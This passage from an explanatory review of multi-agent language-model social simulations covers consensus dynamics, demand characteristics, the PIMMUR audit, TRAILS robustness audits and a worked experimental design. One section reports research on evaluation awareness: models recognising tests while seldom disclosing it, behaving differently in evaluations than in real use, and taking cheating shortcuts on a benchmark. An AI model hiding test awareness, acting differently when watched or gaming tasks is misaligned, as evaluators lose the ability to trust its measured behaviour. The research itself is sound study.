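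The headline is accurate because no instruction asked the agents to agree. But only the list of other agents' choices could distinguish the letters, so an agent could do little except follow the majority, oppose it or pick at random. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", the models' preference for "yes" was so strong that swapping labels could not cancel it.

De Marzo and colleagues describe each model's behaviour with one number. Let $m$ be the difference between the shares of the two opinions, so that a 60–40 split gives $m = 0.2$. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then roughly

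$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The number $\beta$ is the *majority force*. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 1$, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays the same. With $\beta = 0.5$ it joins about 55% of the time and the majority shrinks, while with $\beta = 3.75$ it joins about 82% of the time and the majority grows quickly. The same formula describes how magnets line up in a simple model of a ferromagnet. At a group size of 50, it fitted nine of the ten language models, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

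A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority, but the researchers required every agent to agree. An agent facing a unanimous group still dissents with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, and the number of dissenters grows with the group:

| Majority force | Chance that an agent dissents | Expected dissenters among 50 | Expected dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.9 | 18 |
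| 3.5 | 0.09% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Full agreement is realistic while the expected number is around one or lower, which gives the paper's threshold of $\beta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. Most models also had a weaker majority force in larger groups, so they fell below the rising threshold sooner. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group size tested.

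The evidence for agreement among 1,000 agents is weaker than the news coverage suggested. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at that size comes from a single run, and Claude's result is an inference from its majority force. The simulation also stops as soon as all agents agree, so it doesn't show whether the agreement would last.

In another simulation, the harness gradually split 150 Llama 3 agents into smaller groups that could agree. It separated the agents by opinion whenever they failed to reach unanimity, without giving them a choice.

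Weaker models failed to reach agreement for some reason other than an inability to count. In the opinion experiment, groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never agreed. But when asked for the more frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, the model was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. It apparently could identify the majority but had little tendency to join it.

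AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, compares the limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. These are different abilities, since reading a list of 1,000 letters requires no relationships. De Marzo also told Öz that the results don't show agents working together on complex tasks.

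Agents that have more information than a tally may behave differently. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied over 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and communication improved accuracy. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved the group toward the political right.

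### Why group size cuts both ways

In the naming game, larger groups were more certain to agree on a particular word, but in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiment, larger groups found it harder to agree. This is largely because of what each agent reads. A naming-game agent sees its last five interactions whether the population has ten members or 10,000, so group size changes the role of chance but not how the model responds. In the opinion experiment, each agent reads a list that grows with the group, and the longer list itself weakens the tendency to follow the majority.

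The studies also use different standards of agreement. Flint and colleagues counted a population as converged when 98% of recent interactions succeeded, while De Marzo and colleagues required unanimity. In a naming game with a thousand agents, a population with nine dissenters would meet the first standard but not the second. With 18 dissenters, it would narrowly miss the first as well, because about 3.5% of random pairs would mismatch.

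A shared transcript resembles the opinion experiment in this respect, since every new member adds text that all the others read. Results from small conversations may therefore change as a group grows, both because chance matters less and because each agent responds to a different prompt.

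## Behaviour caused by instructions or by recognising the experiment

The prompt in the naming game didn't mention the expected result, although critics suspected that the models knew it anyway. Other experiments reveal much more. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues that reveal what a study is about. People who notice them may behave as they think the experimenter wants, and the experimenter may then mistake their helpfulness for the effect under study.

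A transcript of language model agents can look like social behaviour even if the agents had little influence on one another. This can happen in two ways. The prompt may instruct the agents to show the behaviour being studied, for example to be biased in a study of bias. Or it may describe a famous experiment that the model recognises from its training data, so that the agents reproduce the known result. Anyone can find an instruction by reading the prompt, but recognition is much harder to detect.

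### Conforming when the experiment has a name

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was obvious, but several others in the room, who were secretly working for Asch, had all just given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with them about a third of the time.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated this with language models. Five scripted peers wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the agent under test replied. Some prompts stated that this was a replication of the Asch experiment, and others called it a group task. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of made-up symbols in some runs, to make the task look less like the published one. These are the shares of wrong answers that followed the group:

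| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform far more than people do. Its replies often gave the correct answer and then overrode it in favour of the group's, so it had not misread the lines. The name may have led the model to recall information about Asch, or it may have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes giving the conformity task a false name to separate these explanations, but has not yet run that test.

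None of the models conformed when Asch's line-judgement experiment wasn't named, although it is one of the best-known set-ups in psychology. Either they didn't recognise the experiment or recognising it had no effect.

Naming an experiment doesn't always produce the textbook effect. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for the *sunk cost* effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. The effect was practically absent in every condition. The *framing* effect did depend on the name. People prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. Without the name, the model's preference for the safe option differed by only 2 percentage points between the two descriptions. With the name, it differed by 62 points in the textbook scenario and 79 in an invented one. Repeating a memorised statistic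 can't explain a larger effect in the invented scenario, but the model may have learned more generally what framing studies find. (Bose used only one scenario of each kind.)

### The PIMMUR principles

Bose's peers were scripted, so the experiment concerns individual agents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for similar problems in simulations of whole groups. They proposed six principles, whose initials form the name:

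| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | Agents differ only in name |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The researcher writes "ten peers chose A" into the prompt |
| Memory | Agents carry information forward and build on it | Each agent only rephrases the last message |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't ask for the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
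| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the study is testing | The set-up closely follows a famous theory |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | Researchers compare them only with a mathematical model |

The principles of minimal control and unawareness correspond to the two kinds of demand characteristics. The principles overlap because a prompt that names the expected result also reveals the study's purpose.

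#### The audit

The 2026 revision of the paper covers 42 studies. Two of the researchers judged the studies against the six principles. They could assess 34 of the studies, and only three met all six.

The paper reports that 90.7% of studies violate at least one principle, but three compliant studies out of 34 would make it 91.2%. No whole number of studies out of 34 or 42 gives 90.7%, though 39 out of 43 does. The difference is too small to affect the argument, but it suggests that the percentage and the count come from different versions of the list.

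A failure rate above 90% also sounds worse than it is, because a single violation is enough to fail. If each study had a two-thirds chance of meeting each principle, independently of the others, the share meeting all six would be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 8.8\%,$$

or almost exactly three out of 34. The headline would therefore be the same if the average study met four of the six principles.

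Some of the judgements are also debatable. The 2025 version counted four studies as fully compliant, including Park and colleagues' Smallville, even though the researchers had scripted part of its Valentine's party.

#### Can models name the experiment?

Zhou and colleagues tested for unawareness by showing each study's prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B and asking each model to name the phenomenon under study. The models identified it in 47.6% of cases, which matches 81 correct answers out of 170 (five models and 34 studies). GPT-4o and Qwen3 did best, with 52.9% each. A study failed the unawareness principle if at least three of the five models identified its purpose.

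However, the question was leading, because it asked whether the instructions replicated a social experiment and which phenomenon the user was "studying on you". As in the naming game, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used this knowledge while playing. The 47.6% is better read as an estimate of how often models could work out the experiment's purpose if they tried.

The models also flagged 65.3% of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. This figure is probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues found that the models often flagged personality descriptions, which the audit instructions explicitly permitted. The researchers counted the compliant studies mainly by their own judgement and used the models as a cross-check.

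### Five reproductions

The audit shows which studies might be affected, but not whether the flaws changed their results. Zhou and colleagues therefore reran five experiments, first in their original form and then in a form meant to satisfy the principles:

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
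| Message chain | Removed the instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages lost their original meaning faster |
| Social balance | Hid the relationships between other agents, added personalities and a group discussion | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Herd effect | Replaced a tally of peers' answers with a discussion | Agents switched to their peers' answer less often |
| Network growth | Replaced counts of friends with personalities and conversations | The network fitted the expected pattern better |

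#### Removing one instruction

The fake news and message chain experiments give the clearest evidence, because only one instruction changed.

In the fake news experiment, 30 agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo talked to one another for 20 rounds. Two of them began with a false story. The original prompt told every agent to "demonstrate" confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted its existing beliefs. Deleting this instruction cut the share of agents that believed the story by 23 percentage points, so the instruction caused a large part of the original result.

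Zhou and colleagues write that the effect "largely collapsed", but about a third of the agents still believed the story. It isn't clear why. The agents may have persuaded one another, or gpt-3.5-turbo may have treated some of the stories as plausible from the start. Showing the same stories to isolated agents would help distinguish these explanations. The share of believers is also an odd measure of confirmation bias, since an agent that favours its existing beliefs should reject a story that contradicts them.

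The sample may also be small. Both percentages match counts out of 180 (101 and 59), the total that a single run with 30 agents for each of the six news stories would give. The paper mentions several runs but not how many.

In the message chain, each agent passed a text on to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. These agents also ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible, and the messages changed faster without that instruction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the prompt produced the accuracy reported earlier. That seems right, but the game is known for distorting messages, and the distortion was stronger without the instruction.

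#### What "balance" measures

The other three reproductions changed several things at once, and the social balance experiment shows why this matters. The psychologist Fritz Heider theorised that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as three mutual friends, or two friends with a common enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original experiment, agents running on Llama 3 70B each read who liked whom and then updated their own attitudes.

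In the new version, the agents had personalities and had to infer the relationships from a group discussion. They also described their attitudes in ordinary language, and a sentiment analysis program classified each description as positive or negative. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of balanced groups.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the result is. Three agents have six attitudes between them, because each has one towards each of the other two. Suppose that a group counts as balanced only if both members of every pair agree on whether they are friends or enemies. If each attitude is friendly with probability $p$, independently of the rest, nearly all the balanced groups will consist of three friends, and their share is about $p^6$:

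- With $p = 0.92$, about 61% of groups are balanced.
- With $p = 0.84$, about 35% are balanced.

These figures are almost the same as the two published results, even though these imaginary agents ignore one another's relationships. A fall of eight percentage points in general friendliness would be enough, and it could come from disagreeable personalities or from a program that classifies lukewarm remarks as negative. To test for balance itself, a researcher would have to compare the groups with shuffled groups that have the same number of friendly attitudes.

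Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the changes. Interaction alone made almost no difference, while adding personalities lowered the balanced share by 14% and enforcing unawareness lowered it by 26%. They also found direct evidence of recognition, because some agents cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. But they enforced unawareness by hiding the relationships between the other agents. An agent that doesn't know its friend has an enemy can't side with its friend, even if it knows Heider's theory. A better test would give agents the same information in a form that doesn't resemble the theory.

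The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper reported that 10.9% of groups were balanced in the new design, while the revision reported 34.4%.

#### Talking instead of counting

The herd effect experiment tested whether GPT-4o mini would abandon its preferred answer to a multiple-choice question. In the original version, the prompt stated how many other agents had chosen each option. Zhou and colleagues replaced these counts with a five-round discussion and instructed the peers to favour a particular answer. The agent then changed its answer less often, and in some conditions the herd effect disappeared.

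Recognising the experiment is one possible explanation, since a tally of other people's choices resembles a textbook conformity study. Another is that a tally is clearer than a discussion. An agent told that ten others chose B has the exact size of the majority, whereas in a discussion it has to work out who agrees with whom and can also judge their arguments. The new design is closer to an ordinary group conversation, so it better indicates how GPT-4o mini would behave in one, but it doesn't show that the original effect came from recognising the experiment.

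#### A pattern that became stronger

In the network experiment, 300 agents joined a social network one at a time, and each could befriend up to three existing members. Human networks often have a few members with very many connections. One explanation is *preferential attachment*, the tendency of newcomers to choose people who are already popular. The original prompt listed how many friends everyone had, which could easily steer an agent towards the popular ones.

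Zhou and colleagues removed the friend counts. Each newcomer instead had a short conversation with every existing member, wrote down an impression of each and used those impressions to choose friends. A few agents still collected many of the connections. The distribution of connections was closer than in the original design to a *power law*, the pattern the theory predicts, with a goodness of fit ($R^2$) of 0.93 compared with 0.56. Its exponent was also closer to that of real Twitter data.

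So the principles don't simply remove social effects. But the result doesn't confirm the original explanation, because newcomers can't choose friends for their popularity if they can't see how popular they are. Early members had more chances to be chosen, and agents with similar tastes may all have liked the same personalities. These causes could produce a few highly connected agents without preferential attachment. A good fit to a power law is also fairly weak evidence by itself, because other skewed distributions can look much the same in a network of 300 agents.

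### When a personality is an instruction

The profile principle can conflict with minimal control. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents different combinations of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness, and argue that these traits represent a varied population rather than steer the result. That is reasonable if the mix of traits resembles that of the people being simulated, but a character description can also act as an instruction.

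Bose tested this with one-sentence personas. An "agreeable" agent was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, while a "disagreeable" one was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing. In the version of the Asch experiment that named the study, the agreeable persona raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46.2%. With the made-up symbols, conformity was only 3.8%. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

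In another test on gpt-oss-120B, a peer either did the agent a favour or didn't, then made a request that would leave the agent worse off. Agents with an agreeable persona always complied and those with a disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. The experiment was meant to measure whether agents return favours, but it measured the effect of the persona instead.

This is another reason to be careful with the social balance result. If the profiles described some agents as disagreeable, those descriptions may have directly reduced the number of friendships. Researchers who need varied agents could first give them backgrounds unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as a home town or an occupation, and then add personality traits in a separate condition.

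### Claims about people and claims about agents

Zhou and colleagues regard their principles as necessary when researchers claim that groups of agents reproduce or predict human behaviour. Even then, they treat realism as something to aim for where data about people are scarce. They accept that simplified designs can help to isolate a mechanism.

The realism principle matters much less for claims about agents alone. A researcher can sensibly ask whether three agents tend to form balanced relationships even if people don't, and should compare the results with chance rather than with human data. The profile principle also matters less, because companies often run many copies of one model, so a group of identical agents may be what a researcher needs to study.

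For both kinds of claim, it matters whether the behaviour depends on instructions or on recognising the experiment. If agents divide their work only when a prompt tells them to complement one another, as in Riedl's theory-of-mind condition, a developer can include that instruction but shouldn't expect the same behaviour without it. A behaviour that depends on agents recognising a laboratory experiment may not appear when they do ordinary work.

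### How often do current models recognise a test?

The five reproductions mostly used old models. Newer ones are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and each developer's newest model outscored its older ones.

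Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition because they asked the models directly. Models seldom mention that they might be in a test when nobody asks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models showed signs of test awareness in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition.

However, a model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

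Anthropic has tried to measure when awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judge model identified a concrete choice shaped by this awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic does not report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

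#### Knowing that it is a test and knowing what it tests

These measurements concern whether a model recognises a test. For demand characteristics to affect its behaviour, the model usually also needs some idea of the expected result, since it can't act out that result otherwise.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested single agents that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated didn't significantly change their success rate. Telling them what the evaluation was testing changed it substantially, and true and false descriptions of the objective moved it in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour.

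An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict this, although its cue hinted at the objective. In a task where models could cheat, peralice added one line telling them that the benchmark measured *agent behaviour*. Shortcuts by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while those by Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% and 53%). The result comes from a single task and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that two versions of the same model can respond very differently to the same cue. A check for demand characteristics on an older model may therefore not hold for its successor.

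Researchers who study groups of agents therefore can't assume that the agents are unaware of the experiment, or confirm it by reading the transcript. They can test how much the agents' guesses about its purpose matter by stating a purpose in the prompt. Suppose that agents divide their work in 60% of runs when the prompt gives no purpose. Researchers could then describe the experiment in one set of runs as a study of how agents divide work, and in another as a study of why they duplicate it. If the agents divide their work in 62% and 58% of these runs, guessing the purpose probably explains little of the original result. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the agents respond strongly to a stated purpose, and the original 60% may partly reflect what they guessed.

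Researchers could ask each agent privately, after the run, what it thought the study was about. Asking earlier or in the shared transcript could create the problem they are trying to detect, because all the other agents would read one agent's guess.

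## Sensitivity to wording, design choices and model, with a worked test

Rewording a prompt can change a group's behaviour even if the new wording gives no hint of what the experiment is about. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned two sentences of a prompt into bullet points, and cooperation between agents collapsed.

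### The same persona as prose, list and table

Two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both chose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the other |
| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

Both agents ran on the same model and had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table, and ran 30 games with each version.

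With GPT-5.2, the list cut cooperation by 76 percentage points compared with the prose. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. An October follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, puts GPT-5.2's cooperation at 98.2% with the prose and 23.0% with the list. It also gives the changes for the table:

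| Model | Change from prose to list | Change from prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

DeepSeek looks insensitive only if one leaves out the table.

The list changes the wording as well as the layout. It drops the opening "You are a strategic participant" and gives "Stay strategic and competitive" a line of its own. The phrases alone can't explain GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation with the list, because the table contains the same four phrases and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose. They could explain Gemini's drop, because the list and the table had the same effect on it. Testing the list's exact phrases in a paragraph would separate the effects of wording and layout.

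The harness also counted any reply it could not read after one retry as a defection. Unreadable replies would have to be extremely common to produce a 75-point gap, but they could affect the smaller gaps.

The researchers also varied how the prompt described the game and how it presented the game's history. A moral description, in which agents could "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" each other, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard description. The format of the history mattered little. Switching between a table and a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. The largest change in any model, 14 points in Gemini, was not statistically significant.

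Because cooperation can't exceed 100%, the 19-point rise under the moral description means that cooperation was at most 81% under the standard one. But GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time in the persona experiment, with the same prose persona and another plain description of the same game. The researchers don't discuss this unplanned difference of at least 17 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of the moral description. It could be due to chance, but the two published descriptions also differ in wording, and only one tells the agents to maximise their total points.

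#### Playing a program and playing a copy

Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, compared with 75 points when two agents played each other. They call this *amplification* by interaction. Claude and Gemini showed it too, but DeepSeek responded less to the list when playing another agent than when playing the programs.

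The table had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, changing cooperation by 59 points against the programs but by only 1 point between agents. Against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest difference possible, and the agents must have defected practically every time with the table and practically never with the prose. Someone who tested only single agents would have worried more about the table than about the list.

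However, the comparison is flawed because the prompts described the opponents differently. They told agents facing a program that their opponent followed a "fixed external policy", and told agents facing each other that the opponent was another model-driven player with the same prompt framing. An agent that knows it is playing a near-copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to choose as it does, so some of the apparent effect of interaction may come from this one line of the prompt.

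### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

The second case is a simulated social network in which a hundred agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, some of them see recent posts by their neighbours in the network and may post, repost, reply or stay silent. Their opinions can't change, so the simulation measures who interacts with whom rather than whether opinions polarise.

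With GPT-5.2, starting the network with more links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same opinion group from 46% to 54%. In a separate comparison, the share was 69% when opponents of regulation held the best-connected positions and 76% when supporters did. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%. Changing how often agents became active or how many rounds they remembered had no significant effect.

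The October study partly reversed these results for the same model. Activity now had a clear effect and the number of posts had none. Ye and colleagues had switched to different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of showing more posts itself also shrank, from 0.030 to 0.001 on their measure of how strongly agents favour their own group. This suggests that findings about which design choices matter need replication, like any other finding.

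The follow-up also tested the layout of the personas in this network. GPT-5.2 agents took the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched decisions whether their persona was prose or a list, but they directed it at the same agent in only 55%. Two runs with identical layouts would also differ somewhat, and the paper gives no figure for that. Still, over 30 pairs of runs, agents with prose personas favoured their own group much less than agents with list personas. Comparing only the kinds of action would not have revealed this difference.

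### The TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues turned these experiences into a procedure called TRAILS, the *Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations*. A *robustness audit* is a planned set of changes that tests whether a stated finding survives. TRAILS sorts the changes into two kinds:

- A change of *design* alters the simulated system, for example the model, the agents' goals, the length of their memory, the network or the size of the group.
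- A change of *representation* keeps the system the same and alters how the prompt presents it, for example the layout, the order of instructions, the agents' names or the format of the history.

The boundary isn't sharp, since turn order appears on both lists, but the distinction is useful because researchers often assume equivalent texts are interchangeable and never test them.

How much testing a study needs depends on its claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. One that explains why something happens should also check the effects of memory, interaction rules and measurement, and one that gives policy advice needs the most testing. Open-ended simulations and high stakes call for more testing still.

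Researchers first state the claim and decide which changes are relevant to it. A relevant change has a counterpart in the phenomenon itself, as network structure does for echo chambers. Bullet points have no such counterpart. The researchers then register the changes and the criteria, run the tests and choose one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every tested change, and the tests are broad and precise enough |
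| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | A choice that should be irrelevant, such as layout, substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to tell |

The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive, because using bullet points overturns it. The claim that an echo chamber is present is harder to classify. In May, Ye and colleagues called it scope-limited because less than half of interactions were within groups in one network, but more than half were in the others. In October, they called it inconclusive because nobody had specified beforehand what counts as an echo chamber.

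The second verdict is the better one, because 50% has no special meaning with three opinion groups. Let $H$ be the share of interactions within groups, $E$ the share expected if agents mixed at random, and $r$ the published measure of how strongly agents favour their own group. Then $r = (H-E)/(1-E)$, and if both published figures use the same groups, the network with the lowest share had

$$E = \frac{H-r}{1-r} = \frac{0.462-0.142}{1-0.142} \approx 0.37.$$

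Agents in that network interacted within their group 46% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. By the "more than chance" criterion, all three networks contained an echo chamber.

#### Two objections

Every empirical method is sensitive to something. Surveys depend on whom they sample, and conventional simulations depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that this is why other fields have developed routines for handling sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, sometimes repeat an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices, called a *multiverse analysis*. Language model simulations need their own routine because a prompt can vary in so many ways and it is hard to predict which of them matter. This is a good reply, since few surveys would shift by 75 points because someone added bullet points.

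The other objection is cost, since nobody can test every variation on every model. Ye and colleagues answer that modest claims need only modest audits, that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim, and that they should disclose what they left untested. Concentrating on the likeliest choices is hard to reconcile with their own finding that one can't tell which choices matter without testing them. A sensible compromise would be to try many variations with a handful of runs each, then repeat at full size those that appear to change the results. Small text-only groups are also cheap to run, though long simulations of whole towns are not. El Kandoussi spent about $300 on 208 conversations, including $200 for the models that coded them, so 30 more would have cost about $43.

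### A worked test

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a group of agents negotiates a division of labour. The experiment below and its results are invented. Ye and colleagues designed TRAILS for simulations of human society and exclude groups built to complete tasks, but its steps apply here too.

Four agents running on the same model have to write 12 small functions for a program, and each function has an automatic test. The agents first talk in a shared transcript, then write code separately. No agent can write more than three functions.

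#### Defining success in advance

A run succeeds if it meets two criteria:

- In the conversation, one agent proposes who should write what, and another agent whom the proposal affects accepts it, objects or suggests a swap.
- Afterwards, at least 10 of the 12 functions have exactly one author, and that author is the agent named in the final agreement.

The first criterion identifies negotiation. The second tests whether the agreement had any effect, and the researcher can check authorship from the harness's log.

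The researcher also decides beforehand how to read the results. Here, "these agents negotiate" will mean that they do so in more than half of all runs. The behaviour counts as typical if the whole 95% interval lies above 50%, as untypical if the whole interval lies below it, and as undecided otherwise. With 30 runs and the interval described below, this means at least 21 successes, at most 9, or something in between. (A developer whose product depends on the behaviour might demand 95% instead of 50%.)

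Trial runs help with writing such definitions, but they shouldn't count towards the result. El Kandoussi used about 35 pilot conversations to develop the coding rules, then froze them and left the pilots out of the statistics.

#### Removing the script

Suppose the prompt reads "You are a team of engineers. Coordinate, and take the role that suits you best." The researcher deletes "team", "coordinate" and "role", so the agents learn only that four participants are in the conversation, that 12 functions must pass their tests and that each participant can write three. The researcher could then restore the words one at a time, much as in El Kandoussi's prompt ablations, to see which ones affect the agents' behavior.

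The limit of three functions still forces the group to spread the work, so it means little that all four agents contribute. The agents can choose only who writes what and how they decide this. Agents named 1 to 4 could each take the next three functions on the list without communicating, so the researcher gives them names with no obvious order.

#### Breaking the supposed cause

Three control conditions use the same model and the same functions:

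- *Isolated agents* get a prompt that mentions nobody else, and they have no conversation.
- *Agents who cannot read each other* get the full prompt and write messages, but the harness withholds the messages from the others.
- *Agents with shuffled transcripts* each read a conversation from a different earlier run before writing code, with the names adjusted. Each agent reads a fluent negotiation, but its peers have read different ones.

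Riedl's identity and time shuffles serve a similar purpose for data that a researcher has already recorded.

The isolated agents can't meet the first criterion at all, so comparing full success rates would repeat the flaw in El Kandoussi's isolated control. The fair comparison is how often at least 10 functions end up with exactly one author. If each agent picked three functions at random, the probability would be

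$$\frac{369{,}600 + 19{,}958{,}400}{220^4} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The 220 is the number of ways to choose three functions from 12. The numerator is the number of perfect divisions plus the number with a single clash, in which two agents write the same function and one function is left unwritten.

Real agents don't pick at random, and the shared habits of copies could make clashes more or less common, so the controls are needed as well as the calculation. Suppose 26 of 30 ordinary groups divide the functions this well, compared with none of the isolated groups, one of the groups whose agents can't read each other's messages, and two of the groups with shuffled transcripts. Reading the same conversation would then account for nearly all of the division.

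#### Checking the coders

A language model can read the transcripts and mark proposals and replies, but people need to check its marks. A common measure of agreement between two coders is *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as objections but share only five of those marks. They agree on 90 messages. Chance alone would give 82, so $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. This happens with real data too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four studies with rare categories in which people agreed on over 85% of the items but scored below 0.45 on a similar measure. The researcher should therefore publish a score for each category, since a high average can hide poor agreement on the rare one that matters.

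Two models can agree with each other and both be wrong. In El Kandoussi's study, the model coders treated messages that tagged every member of the group as responses to the crashed agent. A human reader noticed the mistake, and a filter then removed these cases. The published agreement with the human, 0.73 on average, was measured after this correction, on the same 609 messages in which the mistake was found. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test of the filter.

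Human labels also need scrutiny. In Sun and colleagues' study of puzzle-solving pairs, four experts had an agreement score of only 0.40 on whether every claim in a conversation came from information the agent had. The way people settle such disagreements can change the outcome. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether six models could each replace a human coder. Four passed when the standard was people's original labels, but none passed once the author had ruled on the disputed cases.

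In the worked test, two people independently label 60 transcripts drawn at random from all conditions, without knowing which condition each comes from. The researcher uses their labels to compare the coder's error rates between conditions. If the coder recognises "Sounds good, I'll take those" but misses the terse "ok, 4–6" that another model tends to write, the results will show a false difference between the models.

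#### Counting runs instead of messages

Thirty conversations might contain 1,200 messages but are only 30 independent attempts to divide the work. If an early proposal goes well, the agents may write a dozen friendly acceptances that all depend on it.

The usual correction divides the number of observations by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of agents in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured it for groups of eight copies of Qwen3-122B that discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. The highest design effect was 1.91, which would make 64 agents in eight groups equivalent to about 34 independent agents.

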